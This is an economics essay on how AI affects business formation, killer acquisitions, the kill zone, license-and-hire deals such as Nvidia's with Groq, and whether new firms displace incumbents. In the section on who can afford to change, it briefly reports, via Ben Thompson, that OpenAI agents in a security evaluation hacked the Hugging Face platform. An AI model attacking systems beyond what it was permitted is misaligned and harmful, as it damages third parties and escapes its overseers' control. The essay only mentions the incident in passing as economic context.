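For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Larger and more productive firms used AI more, and older firms used it less. In the more detailed British data, however, when the researchers considered all the factors together, the average age of a firm's directors was among the most reliable predictors of AI use, but the firm's own age was not. An old company might therefore overcome much of its disadvantage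 by appointing younger directors.

In the same survey, about nine in ten executives said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, so adopting AI is not strong evidence that a firm has benefited from it. Executives at larger firms, however, expected greater productivity gains over the next three years.

Some evidence suggests that firms using AI gain at the expense of others. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, studied 2,600 listed American firms with patents from 2011 to 2021. They estimate that AI raised total factor productivity by 8.87 per cent at firms that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7 per cent at those that did not. Babina and colleagues, by contrast, found no productivity gain, perhaps because the two studies used different samples and measures of AI. Acharya, Shao and Xu also compare only listed companies,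 so the losers may have lost to other incumbents rather than to newcomers.

### Buying a rival to stop its product

An incumbent that cannot match a challenger can try to buy it. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 alone in a market, and that it and the challenger would earn 35 each if they competed. An independent challenger would spend the further 20 needed to finish its product, because it expects to earn 35 and keep 15. If the incumbent buys the challenger, finishing the product might raise the incumbent's earnings only from 100 to 110, since most buyers would be its existing customers. The gain of 10 wouldn't cover the 20, so the incumbent would shelve the project. It would still pay up to 65 for the challenger, because competition would reduce its earnings by that much.

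Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) called such deals "killer acquisitions" in a paper of that name, and looked for them among more than 16,000 drug projects. Drug companies report each stage of testing, so outsiders can see when a project stops. The researchers compared purchases where the buyer already had a drug that treated the same disease in the same way with purchases where it did not.

Development continued after 17.5 per cent of acquisitions without such an overlap and 13.4 per cent of those with one, a rate 23.4 per cent lower. If killings explain the whole difference, they made up 23.4 per cent of the overlapping acquisitions. Overlapping acquisitions were 22.7 per cent of the total, so killings would be 5.3 per cent of all acquisitions. Another assumption about what would have happened otherwise gives 7.4 per cent.

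Two other patterns in the data support the explanation. The difference was concentrated among buyers that faced little competition or whose patents had a long time left to run, and overlapping purchases were unusually common just below the value that required notifying the American competition authorities. By this estimate, though, more than nine in ten purchases were not made to shut down a potential competitor's project.

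Such cases are harder to find in software. *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (Gautier and Lamesse, 2020) examined 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought from 2015 to 2017. The buyer usually stopped offering the product under its original name. It may have done so to remove a threat, but the product may also have failed, or the buyer may have wanted only the engineers or the technology. The data could not separate these explanations.

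### The kill zone and the case for buyouts

A dominant platform might discourage challengers that it never buys. Investors use the term "kill zone" for the markets around a platform's business where they avoid funding start-ups. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020), in *Kill Zone*, explain how acquisitions could create one. The first users of a new social app have to learn it and persuade their friends to join. If they expect Facebook to buy the app and adopt its features, they may as well wait. The app then attracts fewer users, so Facebook can buy it cheaply, and investors who foresee this invest less.

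The three economists studied a small sample of nine large software purchases by Google and Facebook. In the three years after a purchase, venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40 per cent relative to the rest of the software industry, and the number of deals fell by more than 20 per cent. *Big Tech platform acquisitions of start-ups and venture capital funding for innovation* (Prado and Bauer, 2022) covers several hundred acquisitions by the largest technology companies and reports instead that venture investment in the same field rose for a while afterwards.

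A rise would make sense, because investors need a way to get their money back and most successful start-ups are sold rather than listed on a stock exchange. In the example above, suppose it costs 25 to build a start-up that threatens the incumbent. Nobody would spend that on a firm that could earn only 15 independently, but many would for a chance to sell it for 40.

Buyouts by established firms increase the number of start-ups, but the public gains nothing if the buyer shelves the product. It does gain if the buyer finishes the product and, for example, sells it to customers the start-up could not reach. A ban on all these buyouts would save some products from being shelved, but it would also keep some start-ups from being founded. The number of new firms is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and one has to check what happened to their products.

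### The AI deals of 2024 to 2026

Large companies have often gained control of AI start-ups' work without buying the start-ups. They pay to license the technology and hire the founders and key staff, leaving a smaller company behind. Because no shares change hands, such a deal may not require the usual merger notification.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and reportedly paid about $650 million. The British competition authority decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology could count as a merger, but cleared the deal because Pi was a weak competitor. Google made a similar deal in August 2024, when it reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence from the chatbot company Character.AI and rehired its two founders. Character.AI kept its app but relied more on other companies' models, which left one fewer independent developer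 of large models.

Nvidia's deal with Groq looks more like the purchase of a rival. Groq designed chips for running AI models, a market that Nvidia dominated. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and other senior staff, for about $20 billion according to CNBC. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier. Nvidia could have paid that premium to avoid competition, or because it expected to sell the technology to far more customers than Groq could. The licence was not exclusive, and Groq continued to run its cloud service, so the deal was not a clear case of buying a rival to shut it down.

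AI coding tools are a useful test of the kill zone because the start-ups selling them compete with their own suppliers. Cursor, an editor that writes and changes code on request, competed with products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic while paying to use models from the last two. Investors still put $2.3 billion into its maker in November 2025, at a valuation of $29.3 billion.

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and later bought Cursor. By early December it had renamed the product Grok Build, after xAI's models (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...*, 2026). The purchase does not fit the definition of a killer acquisition, because the product survived and SpaceX had no leading coding tool to protect. It may strengthen competition by giving a weaker model maker a popular product. But Cursor had let programmers choose among several companies' models, and if SpaceX steers them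 towards Grok, other model makers will lose an independent route to customers.

Buying challengers protects an incumbent only if few others can take their place. In the earlier example, the incumbent could afford four purchases at 15 each, the lowest price a challenger would accept, but a fifth would bring the total to 75, more than the 65 it stands to lose. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its leaders. Within days another start-up, Cognition, had bought the rest of Windsurf, and Google still faced competition from Cursor, another coding tool. If AI makes software cheaper to build and copy, buying software challengers should become less effective. Acquisitions remain more promising in chip design, where a new challenger needs years of work, as well as engineers whom the incumbent may already have hired.

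## Whether AI brings more new firms

AI makes it cheaper to start a company, and buying up challengers gets expensive if new ones keep appearing. After seven years building a data business with over 100 employees, Maor Shlomo wanted to see what he could build with none. Fortune (2026) reports that he took four months to build Base44, a service that lets people without technical training create software by describing it to a chatbot. It earned nearly $1.5 million from subscriptions within a month of its launch in February 2025, and by June the website company Wix had bought it for $80 million.

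Few founders have Shlomo's experience, and his success is weak evidence of how many other people will try to start firms. But most founders face the cost he avoided.

### How AI lowers the cost of entry

A new firm used to need to hire a programmer, a marketer and a lawyer before its first sale, or find co-founders who would do the work for a share of the company. An AI system can now do part of each job for a monthly subscription.

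Suppose a physiotherapist has an idea for appointment software with a one in ten chance of earning profits worth $1 million, so the idea is worth $100,000 on average. It isn't worth trying if the first version costs $150,000 to build, but it is if AI cuts the cost to $50,000. An idea worth $300,000 would be worth trying at either cost. So the extra firms come from ideas with smaller expected profits, and many of them will probably be small.

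*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) distinguishes "AI-enabled" firms, which use AI to do their own work, from "AI-native" firms, whose products would not work without it. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements is AI-enabled. Base44 is AI-native because AI made its product possible. Among the start-ups founded since 2023 that the researchers could classify, 42.8 per cent were AI-native. Hardly any AI-native firms build their own foundation models, and about 95 per cent depend on outside AI suppliers to a high or moderate degree. They would therefore struggle if those suppliers stopped providing access to their best models.

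AI also lowers the cost of running a firm after it has opened. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the arrival of cloud computing, when start-ups could rent servers from Amazon instead of buying them. Investors responded to cloud computing by investing smaller amounts in more companies. Similarly, after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, venture capital firms that had invested mainly in fields where AI can do much of the work cut their average first investment by about 12 per cent and made about 7 per cent more first investments.

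### What the official American count measures

Americans file about half a million business applications a month. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of 12 November 2026 gives 501,609 for October. Each is a request for the tax number a business needs before it can pay wages, but many people who work alone also apply for one, for instance to open a business bank account. The bureau projects that October's applications will produce 27,867 businesses with employees within four quarters, or about one for every 18 applications.

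The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, April 2026* (2026) contains a fuller breakdown:

| April 2026 | Number | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 503,171 | 100% |
| High-propensity applications | 146,782 | 29.2% |
| Applications from corporations | 41,691 | 8.3% |
| Applications with a planned date for first wages | 35,775 | 7.1% |
| Projected employers within eight quarters | 38,954 | 7.7% |
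| Projected employers within four quarters | 28,479 | 5.7% |

An application counts as high-propensity if it comes from a corporation, mentions hiring or a date for first wages, or belongs to one of several industries in which new firms have often gone on to hire. Legal services are one of these industries, so the group includes a lawyer who plans to work alone with an AI system. The 29 per cent is not a forecast of how many applicants will hire, although journalists often describe high-propensity applications as those from businesses likely to do so. Even if every projected employer came from this group, fewer than one in five high-propensity applicants would have an employee within a year.

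In January 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau removed applications connected with internet sales from its high-propensity and corporate series, after reviewing which kinds of application tend to lead to a business with employees. It revised the whole series back to 2004, according to *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), so comparisons within the revised series are sound. But comparing a 2026 figure with one published in 2025 will understate growth or show a fall that did not happen, because the older figure includes online sellers.

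Two recent accounts disagree about whether business applications from likely employers are rising. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* reports Nasdaq's analysis of Census data, which found that applications from one-person firms had risen by more than 20 per cent since early 2025, while those from likely employers had stayed largely flat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites a Bank of America Institute report in which high-propensity applications, those considered likely to lead to firms with employees, rose by 15.1 per cent in the year to January 2026. The accounts may differ partly because the bank's figure compares two single months, and monthly totals are erratic. Total applications fell by 5.8 per cent between January and February 2026.

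Even the rise in one-person firms may reflect less new business activity than it seems. Wink's *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (2026) reports that solo filings have doubled since 2019 but the number of full-time owners has not grown, which suggests that many of the new businesses are sidelines. But a business without employees need not be small. Chase's *June Small Business Pulse* (2026) estimates that people working alone run about 10 per cent of million-dollar businesses.

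The projections of employer businesses may miss the effects of AI. In spring 2026, the bureau had actual counts of firms that hired within four quarters only for applications filed up to December 2022, one month after the release of ChatGPT. It estimates the number for later applications from how similar ones turned out in the past. Those estimates are too high if AI now lets founders work alone when they would once have hired people, and too low if it helps more new firms survive long enough to hire.

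### Entry in industries where AI can do more of the work

Economists cannot use national totals alone to separate AI's effect on new firms from other changes in American business since 2022. They therefore use a method called difference-in-differences to compare industries by their AI exposure, meaning the share of their tasks that AI can do or assist. If the number of new firms rose more in exposed industries than in others after ChatGPT appeared, AI is a plausible cause, provided that nothing else favoured the same industries at the same time.

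Bena and colleagues measured exposure to AI by the tasks that people ask Anthropic's Claude to perform. They counted new firms in nearly 300 American industries from 2020 to 2024 using Data Axle, a commercial business database. After 2022, the number of new firms rose by over 20 per cent more in the more exposed half of industries than in the other half. All the extra firms were small for their industry. In a separate sample of innovative start-ups, those in exposed fields had about one fewer employee at the end of their first year than they would otherwise have had, a reduction of nearly 25 per cent.

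When the same researchers used the official applications, up to April 2025, more and less exposed sectors differed by only 3.8 per cent. One reason the difference is smaller here is that the official figures divide the economy into about 20 broad sectors, each of which mixes exposed industries with unexposed ones, and this would make the effect look smaller than it is.

But the higher figure is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 4 to 47 per cent, so it barely conflicts with the official data. The calculation also gives every industry the same weight, and in half the yearly industry counts there were seven new firms or fewer. In an industry with seven, this method would treat two more as an effect of roughly 20 per cent. The figure therefore does not show that the exposed half of the economy gained a fifth more firms.

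Another possible problem is that the Claude data come from December 2024, so an industry might rank as exposed partly because it was already full of new firms using AI. This probably did not distort the result much, because the ranking closely resembles older ones that other researchers based on job descriptions.

Gupta and colleagues found a smaller rise among start-ups of the kind that seek venture capital. They divided the country into 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new start-ups rose by about 6 per cent more in the exposed markets than in the others, and the average new firm there was 7 per cent smaller.

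They also followed 94,789 start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, using employees' LinkedIn profiles. They estimate that a start-up would have cut employment by about 8 per cent if AI could help with all its tasks, and that one with typical exposure cut it by about 3 per cent. Most of the cuts were among junior staff and people who carried out others' plans. Jobs at the extra new firms roughly made up for these losses, so total start-up employment in exposed markets did not change significantly.

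The estimate for existing start-ups is more reliable than the one for new start-ups because it controls for anything that affected a whole industry or a whole state in a given quarter. The estimate for new start-ups cannot fully control for these influences. If investors put a lot of money into software for reasons unrelated to AI exposure, the extra software firms could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The sample also leaves out most ordinary businesses, such as hairdressers and bookkeepers.

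Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, covers all kinds of business across 19 sectors and has the most recent data, up to March 2026. Between October 2022 and March 2026, applications to start a business rose by 46 per cent in professional services, which are highly exposed to AI, and by 7 per cent in construction, which is not. One exception to the pattern is finance, the most exposed sector. Its applications rose by only 7 per cent, half as much as in hotels and restaurants, where AI can do little of the work. On average, each extra point on an exposure scale that runs from about −2 for farming to +2 for finance went with 15 percentage points more growth.

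The gap between exposed and unexposed sectors opened slightly in early 2023, closed, and then returned in spring 2024. It was statistically significant in every month from May 2024 and kept widening. Gallacher suggests that AI systems able to carry out a series of steps by themselves may be the reason it returned. The average effect over the entire period since ChatGPT's release is too small to distinguish from zero. A late start would explain this, but with only 19 sectors, a few unusual ones can also change the result.

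Applications with a planned date for first wages fell over the same period. Based on the regression coefficients, a sector in the middle of the exposure scale had about 28 per cent fewer in March 2026 than in October 2022, and even a sector as exposed as finance would have had about 5 per cent fewer. Gallacher is right that exposed sectors did better than others on this measure, but only in the sense that their applications fell less.

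Corporate applications also fell. Gallacher calls them "corrected" applications and treats them as a count that excludes firms unlikely to hire. The Census Bureau defines them only as applications from corporations, so the fall could partly mean that more founders are choosing another legal form.

### Small firms in China

Chinese registrations show the same shift towards small firms, under different laws and with different AI suppliers. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024. They divided China into 166,156 cells of about five square kilometres each. They counted a cell as exposed to AI if anyone there had applied for an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, assuming that people who understand AI use it first. They compared exposed cells with others in the same city during the same quarter.

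After ChatGPT's release, exposed cells gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. That adds up to some 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 per cent of all new Chinese firms. The whole increase came from firms with registered capital below 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000), while the number of larger new firms fell. These larger firms make up over half of all registrations, so most are quite ordinary companies. Some of the fall may come from founders starting a smaller firm instead of a larger one. People who had founded firms before also registered smaller ones after ChatGPT's release.

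Cai and colleagues checked whether the effect arose because innovative neighbourhoods were doing well in general. When they sorted cells by patents in fields other than AI, most of the effect vanished. City government subsidies for AI districts could still explain the result, since the study counts those districts as exposed. Comparing cells within a city accounts for city-wide policies but not for a subsidy to one science park. However, the extra firms were mostly in retail, business services and online platforms, and a subsidy aimed at AI developers would not obviously produce more shops.

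The 6 per cent figure rests on the assumption that AI had no effect in cells without AI patents. The national effect was larger if AI encouraged founders there too, and smaller if some founders merely registered in an AI district instead of a neighbouring one.

### Why the 2012 wave of AI was different

Earlier AI did not have this effect. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to invest in deep learning, the technique behind it. *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship* (Yan and Zhou, 2026) tracks American workers from 2007 to 2019 through their LinkedIn profiles. People in industries exposed to deep learning became hardly any more likely to found a first company than people elsewhere. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about a fifth fewer first-time founders to over a third more.

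One group did respond. Among people who had worked as researchers or engineers, the rate of founding a first company rose by 58 per cent. This makes sense if lower costs encourage entry. Anyone can now give instructions to a chatbot, but in 2012 a firm needed specialists to build an AI system, so the technology made entry cheaper only for specialists.

Yet when Yan and Zhou applied the same method to ChatGPT, the increase in new founders again came from technical people. Before ChatGPT's release, about 54 in every 100,000 researchers and engineers in less exposed industries founded a first company each quarter. Afterwards, exposure to AI added about 26. Among other workers it added about 3 to a base of 48, which is too few to distinguish from chance. For all workers together it added 7 to a base of 49, which Yan and Zhou call near zero. That is a small number of people, but it is 14 per cent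 more first-time founders, which is in the same range as the estimates from firm data.

LinkedIn is a loose measure because anybody can add "founder" to a profile, but the pattern agrees with what Bena and colleagues found about people who start firms in exposed industries. After 2022, these founders were less likely to have been managers and more likely to come from jobs that AI can assist. They also listed raising capital and making deals among their skills less often. So far, AI seems to have done more to help engineers start firms without a business partner than to help salespeople start firms without an engineer. This could change, since the LinkedIn data stop in early 2025, about when Base44 was launched.

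### Other reasons for the rise

The American boom began before most people had used generative AI. Business applications surged after the pandemic began in 2020, following the long decline in firm entry. The share of LinkedIn users who call themselves founders was flat at about 7.3 per cent from 2014 to 2019 and also started to rise in 2020. Any increase measured from 2019, such as the doubling of solo filings, therefore includes several years of growth that AI cannot explain.

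Remote work is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can assist. When Gallacher compared 82 narrower industries, AI exposure alone seemed to have a strong effect. That effect disappeared once Gallacher accounted for the share of jobs that can be done remotely, while the effect of remote work remained strong. Gallacher replies that remote work is almost a by-product of AI exposure, since both depend on working at a computer, so controlling for it removes part of the effect being measured. That is a fair point, but if the two effects cannot be separated in the data, the data do not support a confident claim about AI.

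Timing is more useful for separating the effect of AI from that of remote work. Remote work spread in 2020, whereas the gap between exposed and unexposed sectors has widened since spring 2024. Remote work could have had a delayed effect, but the four-year delay would need an explanation. Liya Palagashvili also dates the change to 2024. The Hoover Institution (2026), which discussed Palagashvili's paper on independent work in a podcast, described the paper's evidence as suggesting that AI has helped one-person businesses grow since that year.

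Bena and colleagues found little sign that layoffs lead people to start their own firms. Founders in exposed fields became more likely to come from fast-growing employers but no more likely to come from shrinking ones, and they did not take pay cuts more often. Gupta and colleagues found that exposure to AI made start-up employees more likely to leave their jobs, but not more likely to leave to found a company. Both studies cover innovative start-ups, so they would not include a laid-off accountant who registers as a consultant. If there were many such people, however, the number of full-time owners should have grown.

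Tax rules probably explain part of the increase. Axios notes that changes in tax policy pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. An existing seller who registers adds to the count of applications without adding a firm to the market. A single industry can also move the total. In the Census figures for early 2026, retail applications fell by about 32,500 between January and February, more than the fall in all applications together. AI did not become less useful to retailers in those weeks, so paperwork is a more likely cause of the drop.

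Online sellers cannot account for the whole rise in one-person firms, though. Nearly half of the growth Nasdaq found came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services. The three closest Census sectors made up only about 22 per cent of all applications in April 2026. Nasdaq's grouping may not match those sectors exactly, but the growth is clearly concentrated in these industries.

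### How much of the rise is due to AI

Given these objections, the best-supported result is that AI has brought more very small firms into the industries where it can do much of the work. Studies using business databases, tax applications and Chinese registrations all support this, and they have different weaknesses. Several estimates of the increase are between about 4 and 6 per cent. The 20 per cent figure may be right for narrow industries such as software, but it is too uncertain to apply to the whole economy.

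An effect of that size explains only a small part of the boom. According to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026), Americans filed 5.6 million business applications in 2025, and applications had risen by 24 per cent since ChatGPT's launch. If AI raised applications by 3.8 per cent in the more exposed sectors and not at all elsewhere, it would account for at most 4 or 5 of those 24 percentage points. Its contribution could be larger, because comparing industries cannot detect help that AI gives to founders in all of them. The 3.8 per cent estimate also comes from data that end in April 2025, and the gap between sectors was still growing a year later.

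The evidence for more employer businesses is much weaker. Between February and October 2026, monthly applications rose by 1 per cent, but the number that the Census Bureau expects to become employers fell by about 4 per cent. The best evidence for an increase comes from payroll records, which do not depend on projections. Bena and colleagues found that, up to 2024, employment in firms less than two years old rose by about 7 per cent more in exposed industries than in others. This would mean at least some of the extra firms hire people, but the estimate is only weakly significant. It also compares exposed industries with the rest, so it does not show that the total number of new employers grew.

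The entry rate of employers could still recover, despite the slow growth of the labour force, if new firms are smaller. If AI lets a new firm start with a quarter fewer employees, as in the sample of innovative start-ups, the same number of workers can staff a third more firms.

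## Whether the new firms displace established ones

A new firm displaces an established one only if it survives, grows and wins customers the established firm would otherwise have kept. It has to do this before the established firm copies its product or buys the new firm.

AI can help new firms grow faster and still leave established ones safer. A start-up with 1,000 customers that doubles them every year would take ten years to catch up with an incumbent that has a million. If AI let it triple them every year instead, it would take a little over six. But if the same AI let the incumbent copy the product after six months, the start-up would have fewer than 2,000 customers when it lost its advantage.

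### More creative but less destructive

In *Why Generative AI Can Make Creative Destruction More Creative but Less Destructive*, the economists Pehr-Johan Norbäck and Lars Persson (2024) describe how AI could make start-ups bolder but less likely to displace established firms. The incumbent starts with better machine learning and also has operational data, such as records of past orders, prices and delivery times. As machine learning makes these data more useful, founders without them find it harder to take the incumbent's business, but those who still try choose riskier and more original projects.

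For example, a founder might want to compete with a grocery delivery company that has ten years of data on orders and routes. The safe project is a slightly better delivery service, which has an 80 per cent chance of working and would be worth $50 million if it did. The bold project is a new kind of service, which has a 30 per cent chance of working and would be worth $100 million if it did. If the founder and the incumbent have the same data, the safe project is worth $40 million on average and the bold one $30 million, so the founder chooses the safe one.

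Now suppose that only the incumbent has the data, and a newcomer would lose $30 million while collecting its own. The founder takes this loss only if the product works, because otherwise it is never launched. The safe project is now worth 80 per cent of $20 million, or $16 million. The bold project is worth 30 per cent of $70 million, or $21 million, so the founder switches to it. The chance that a successful challenger appears falls from 80 to 30 per cent, but any challenger that does appear brings a bigger improvement.

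In this example, the founder switches projects once the lack of data costs more than $20 million. If it costs more than $100 million, neither project is worth trying, so the incumbent's data keep the founder out of the market.

Norbäck and Persson conclude that giving everyone access to incumbents' data may not be the best policy, because it could lead founders back to safe projects. They favour helping founders get machine learning tools, for instance through open-source software. If better tools raised the bold project's chance of success from 30 to 45 per cent, its value would rise to $31.5 million even without the incumbent's data. Innovation would then become more creative and more destructive. General AI models may already have this effect in trades where they can replace an incumbent's data.

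Data also affect what happens after the bold project succeeds. Suppose the founder would earn $70 million by competing, after paying for data, and this would cut the incumbent's profit from $150 million to $90 million. If the incumbent bought the product instead, it could use its own data and avoid the competition. It might then earn $200 million before the purchase price, more than the $160 million the two would earn in total as competitors. Any price between $70 million and $110 million would make both better off, so the founder sells. Customers get the new service, but the incumbent keeps its position.

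The founder would compete if the incumbent could make only $150 million with the new service, perhaps because running it alongside the old one would be too disruptive. The incumbent would then pay at most $60 million, less than the founder could earn alone. So incumbents are most at risk from products that don't fit the way they already work.

### Who can afford to change

Charles Ferguson thinks AI products are of this kind. In *How AI Will Disrupt Big Tech* (Project Syndicate, 2025), he argued that the technology sector would be the first major victim of AI. Its largest companies had built their businesses on rigid ways of using computers, such as forms, menus and lists of links, and AI lets people ask for what they want. He considered Google the most obvious victim because most of its revenue comes from advertisements in search results. A chatbot that answers the question directly leaves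 less room for those advertisements, so Google could hardly respond "without destroying itself".

This is Arrow's replacement effect applied to one company. The effect makes an incumbent reluctant to move first, but it weakens once a rival is taking the incumbent's customers, because the incumbent then has less old profit to protect by waiting. Ferguson noted that Google had released an AI Mode for search, though belatedly. Microsoft and Salesforce, which Ferguson also listed among the giants that AI might supersede, were still growing in 2026. In July, Microsoft reported its fastest cloud computing growth in four years. Part of that growth may come from challengers, since AI companies are among its cloud customers.

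Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, expects incumbents to lose for a different reason. *Autonomy and Innovation* (Thompson, 2026) starts with an incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI employee later said that fully automated attacks were now possible, but that nobody had shown the same for defence. Thompson thinks incentives favour the attacker, and that the same dynamic will limit incumbents and help start-ups in the long run.

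The comparison is persuasive because an attacker loses little if an unsupervised agent makes a mistake, while a defender has working systems to protect. Suppose that letting AI handle insurance claims without human approval would earn any insurer an extra $20 million in profit but carry a 5 per cent risk of a ruinous mistake. An established insurer worth $1 billion would face an expected loss of $50 million, so it keeps its human approvals. A start-up worth $2 million would face an expected loss of only $100,000, so it has a strong reason to go ahead.

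*AI's Uneven Arrival* (Thoresson, 2025) summarises a more ordinary obstacle that Thompson had pointed to earlier. An AI agent in an existing organisation has to replace people, and much of what they know is unwritten, while a new company can arrange its work around AI from the beginning. Thompson therefore expected new companies to become the most important customers for AI agents, and established companies with real advantages outside software to take years to change.

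Both arguments explain why incumbents might adopt AI slowly, but whether new firms displace them also depends on customers. The insurer's customers share the risk of a ruinous mistake, and many of them may prefer a company that has $1 billion to lose. Caution hurts an incumbent most where mistakes do little harm, as in drafting advertisements, and it may attract customers in payroll, medicine or banking.

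Incumbents also remain part of customers' daily work. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customers, introduced a plugin in December 2026 that lets people use its data through ChatGPT. It already had similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a Salesforce executive as saying that customers' existing permissions, workflows and controls carry over. A start-up would have to rebuild all of these for each customer before it could replace Salesforce. But the plugin also creates a risk for Salesforce, because salespeople who only use ChatGPT may not notice or care when their employer changes the database behind it.

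### Survival and growth since 2022

If AI is helping new firms win customers, more of them should survive, but there is little sign of this so far. In 2025, 77.9 per cent of new American business establishments were still active after a year, slightly fewer than in 2024 and down from 79.4 per cent in 2019 (Fairlie, 2026, *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States*).

This small change is hard to interpret. Survival normally depends on the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024) shows that it was generally lowest for establishments born in the recession years of 2001 and 2008. Survival could also fall because cheap AI leads people to try weaker ideas, in which case the number of successful firms could rise along with the number of failures. The figures count establishments, so they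 include new branches of old chains, and the 2025 rate follows businesses only up to March of that year.

Growth is more informative than survival, and it too has changed only modestly. The share of adults who start a business in an average month rose about 16 per cent, from 0.31 per cent in 2019 to 0.36 per cent in 2025. Jobs at employers in their first year rose only about 4 per cent, from 5.1 to 5.3 per 1,000 people, still far below the 1997 peak of 7.9. These figures do not rule out displacement, since a start-up that uses AI instead of staff could take many customers without creating many jobs, but they make it unlikely that many large new employers have already appeared.

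New businesses also start small. In March 2025, establishments less than a year old made up 11 per cent of American establishments but employed only 3 per cent of private-sector workers, according to *The Age of Oregon’s Private Business Establishments*. Those opened before March 1993 made up 14 per cent and employed 38 per cent. The average old establishment therefore had about ten times as many workers as the average new one.

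Most of today's newcomers will close before they reach that size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) reports that 34.7 per cent of establishments born in 2013 were still operating ten years later. Firms founded after ChatGPT's release were at most four years old in December 2026, so it is too early to compare their ten-year growth with that of older firms.

The firms that AI has multiplied may be unlikely to threaten incumbents. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) examines new ventures at launch and finds that the number with a single founder grew after generative AI appeared. But teams produced a large and growing share of the highest-ranked ventures. Early rankings only roughly predict later sales, but they suggest that the number of firms can rise much faster than the number of serious challengers.

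### Measuring losses to rivals' inventions

Displacement can also appear as losses among established firms. The earlier series on the four largest firms in each industry showed less displacement after 2000, but it ends before ChatGPT's release. It also counts only changes of rank, so it misses a leader that loses many customers but stays in the top four. For example, Cisco's share of the Ethernet switch market fell from about 62 per cent in 2013 to 55 per cent in 2017, as competitors such as Arista and Huawei offered software-based alternatives.

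Kakhbod and colleagues give this example in their work on a measure that can detect such partial losses. They used a language model to summarise each listed American company's patents from the previous five years. They also used language models to summarise the technology described in each company's annual reports, separating what the company sold from what it used to run its business. Another program turned each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for similar technologies.

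The paper measures each company's exposure by adding up how closely its technology resembles every other company's patents, with more weight on valuable patents. A company has high exposure if other firms are making important inventions close to what it sells or how it works. For example, a film manufacturer has high exposure when others are inventing digital cameras, even if it holds no digital camera patents itself.

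The measure gives sensible results for well-known cases. Kodak was in the most exposed fifth of consumer-goods companies in the late 1990s and again in the years before its bankruptcy in 2012. Ford's exposure rose from the 39th to the 68th percentile among car companies by 2017–2019, while Tesla's was at the 39th. Apple, which displaced other firms, had below-average exposure for its industry.

Kakhbod and colleagues then compared exposure with company performance between 1997 and 2019. When exposure was one standard deviation higher, profit growth was 10.6 per cent lower over the next year and 29.0 per cent lower over five years. Revenue growth was lower by a similar amount over one year and by 30.8 per cent over five. For employment, the figures were 7.5 and 23.9 per cent.

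These figures are differences in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, after five years profit was about 25 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, revenue 27 per cent and employment 21 per cent. The average company's profit grew by 15.3 per cent over five years, so profit at a company with this much extra exposure would have fallen by about 13 per cent. Most of the losses come after the first year.

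The researchers compared companies in the same industry and allowed for sales growth among close competitors. This matters because companies in stagnant markets tend to have higher exposure, and their profits might fall anyway. Exposure measured three or five years earlier predicted much less, as one would expect if new inventions were reducing profits. But this is still a correlation, and some other change in a company's field could have both attracted inventors and reduced its profits.

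The measure's main weakness for the question about AI is that it uses patents from listed companies. It therefore shows what established firms lose to other established firms, but misses unpatented software and inventions by start-ups that have not gone public. By this measure, more exposed industries had a wider gap between fast-growing and slow-growing firms, but no faster growth in average productivity.

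*New Technology Sectoral Disruptions* (Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips, 2026) compares how small and large listed firms fared when the patents of several related industries moved in the same direction at once, as happened when the internet spread. In the three years after such a disruption began, small firms raised their research spending and grew faster, while large firms cut research and their sales growth weakened. The researchers liken this to Netflix adapting to streaming while cable and satellite companies struggled.

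If AI follows this pattern, found in 70 years of data, it should favour challengers. But small listed companies are often established firms themselves, and the study does not trace whether they took customers from large ones. In the decade before ChatGPT, investment in AI helped larger listed firms but not the smallest third, so new technologies may not always favour small firms.

### Software companies in 2026

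Investors briefly expected AI to ruin established firms across the software industry. Sunil (2026) reports in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* that the S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26 per cent between late January and April 2026. People called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after SaaS (software as a service), which is software sold by subscription.

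Investors mainly feared that companies might use AI tools such as Claude Code to build their own software instead of renting it, and that software firms that charge per user might lose revenue if AI let their customers employ fewer people. In neither case does a new software firm take the market, so even a collapse in revenue would not have been clear evidence of creative destruction in the narrow sense.

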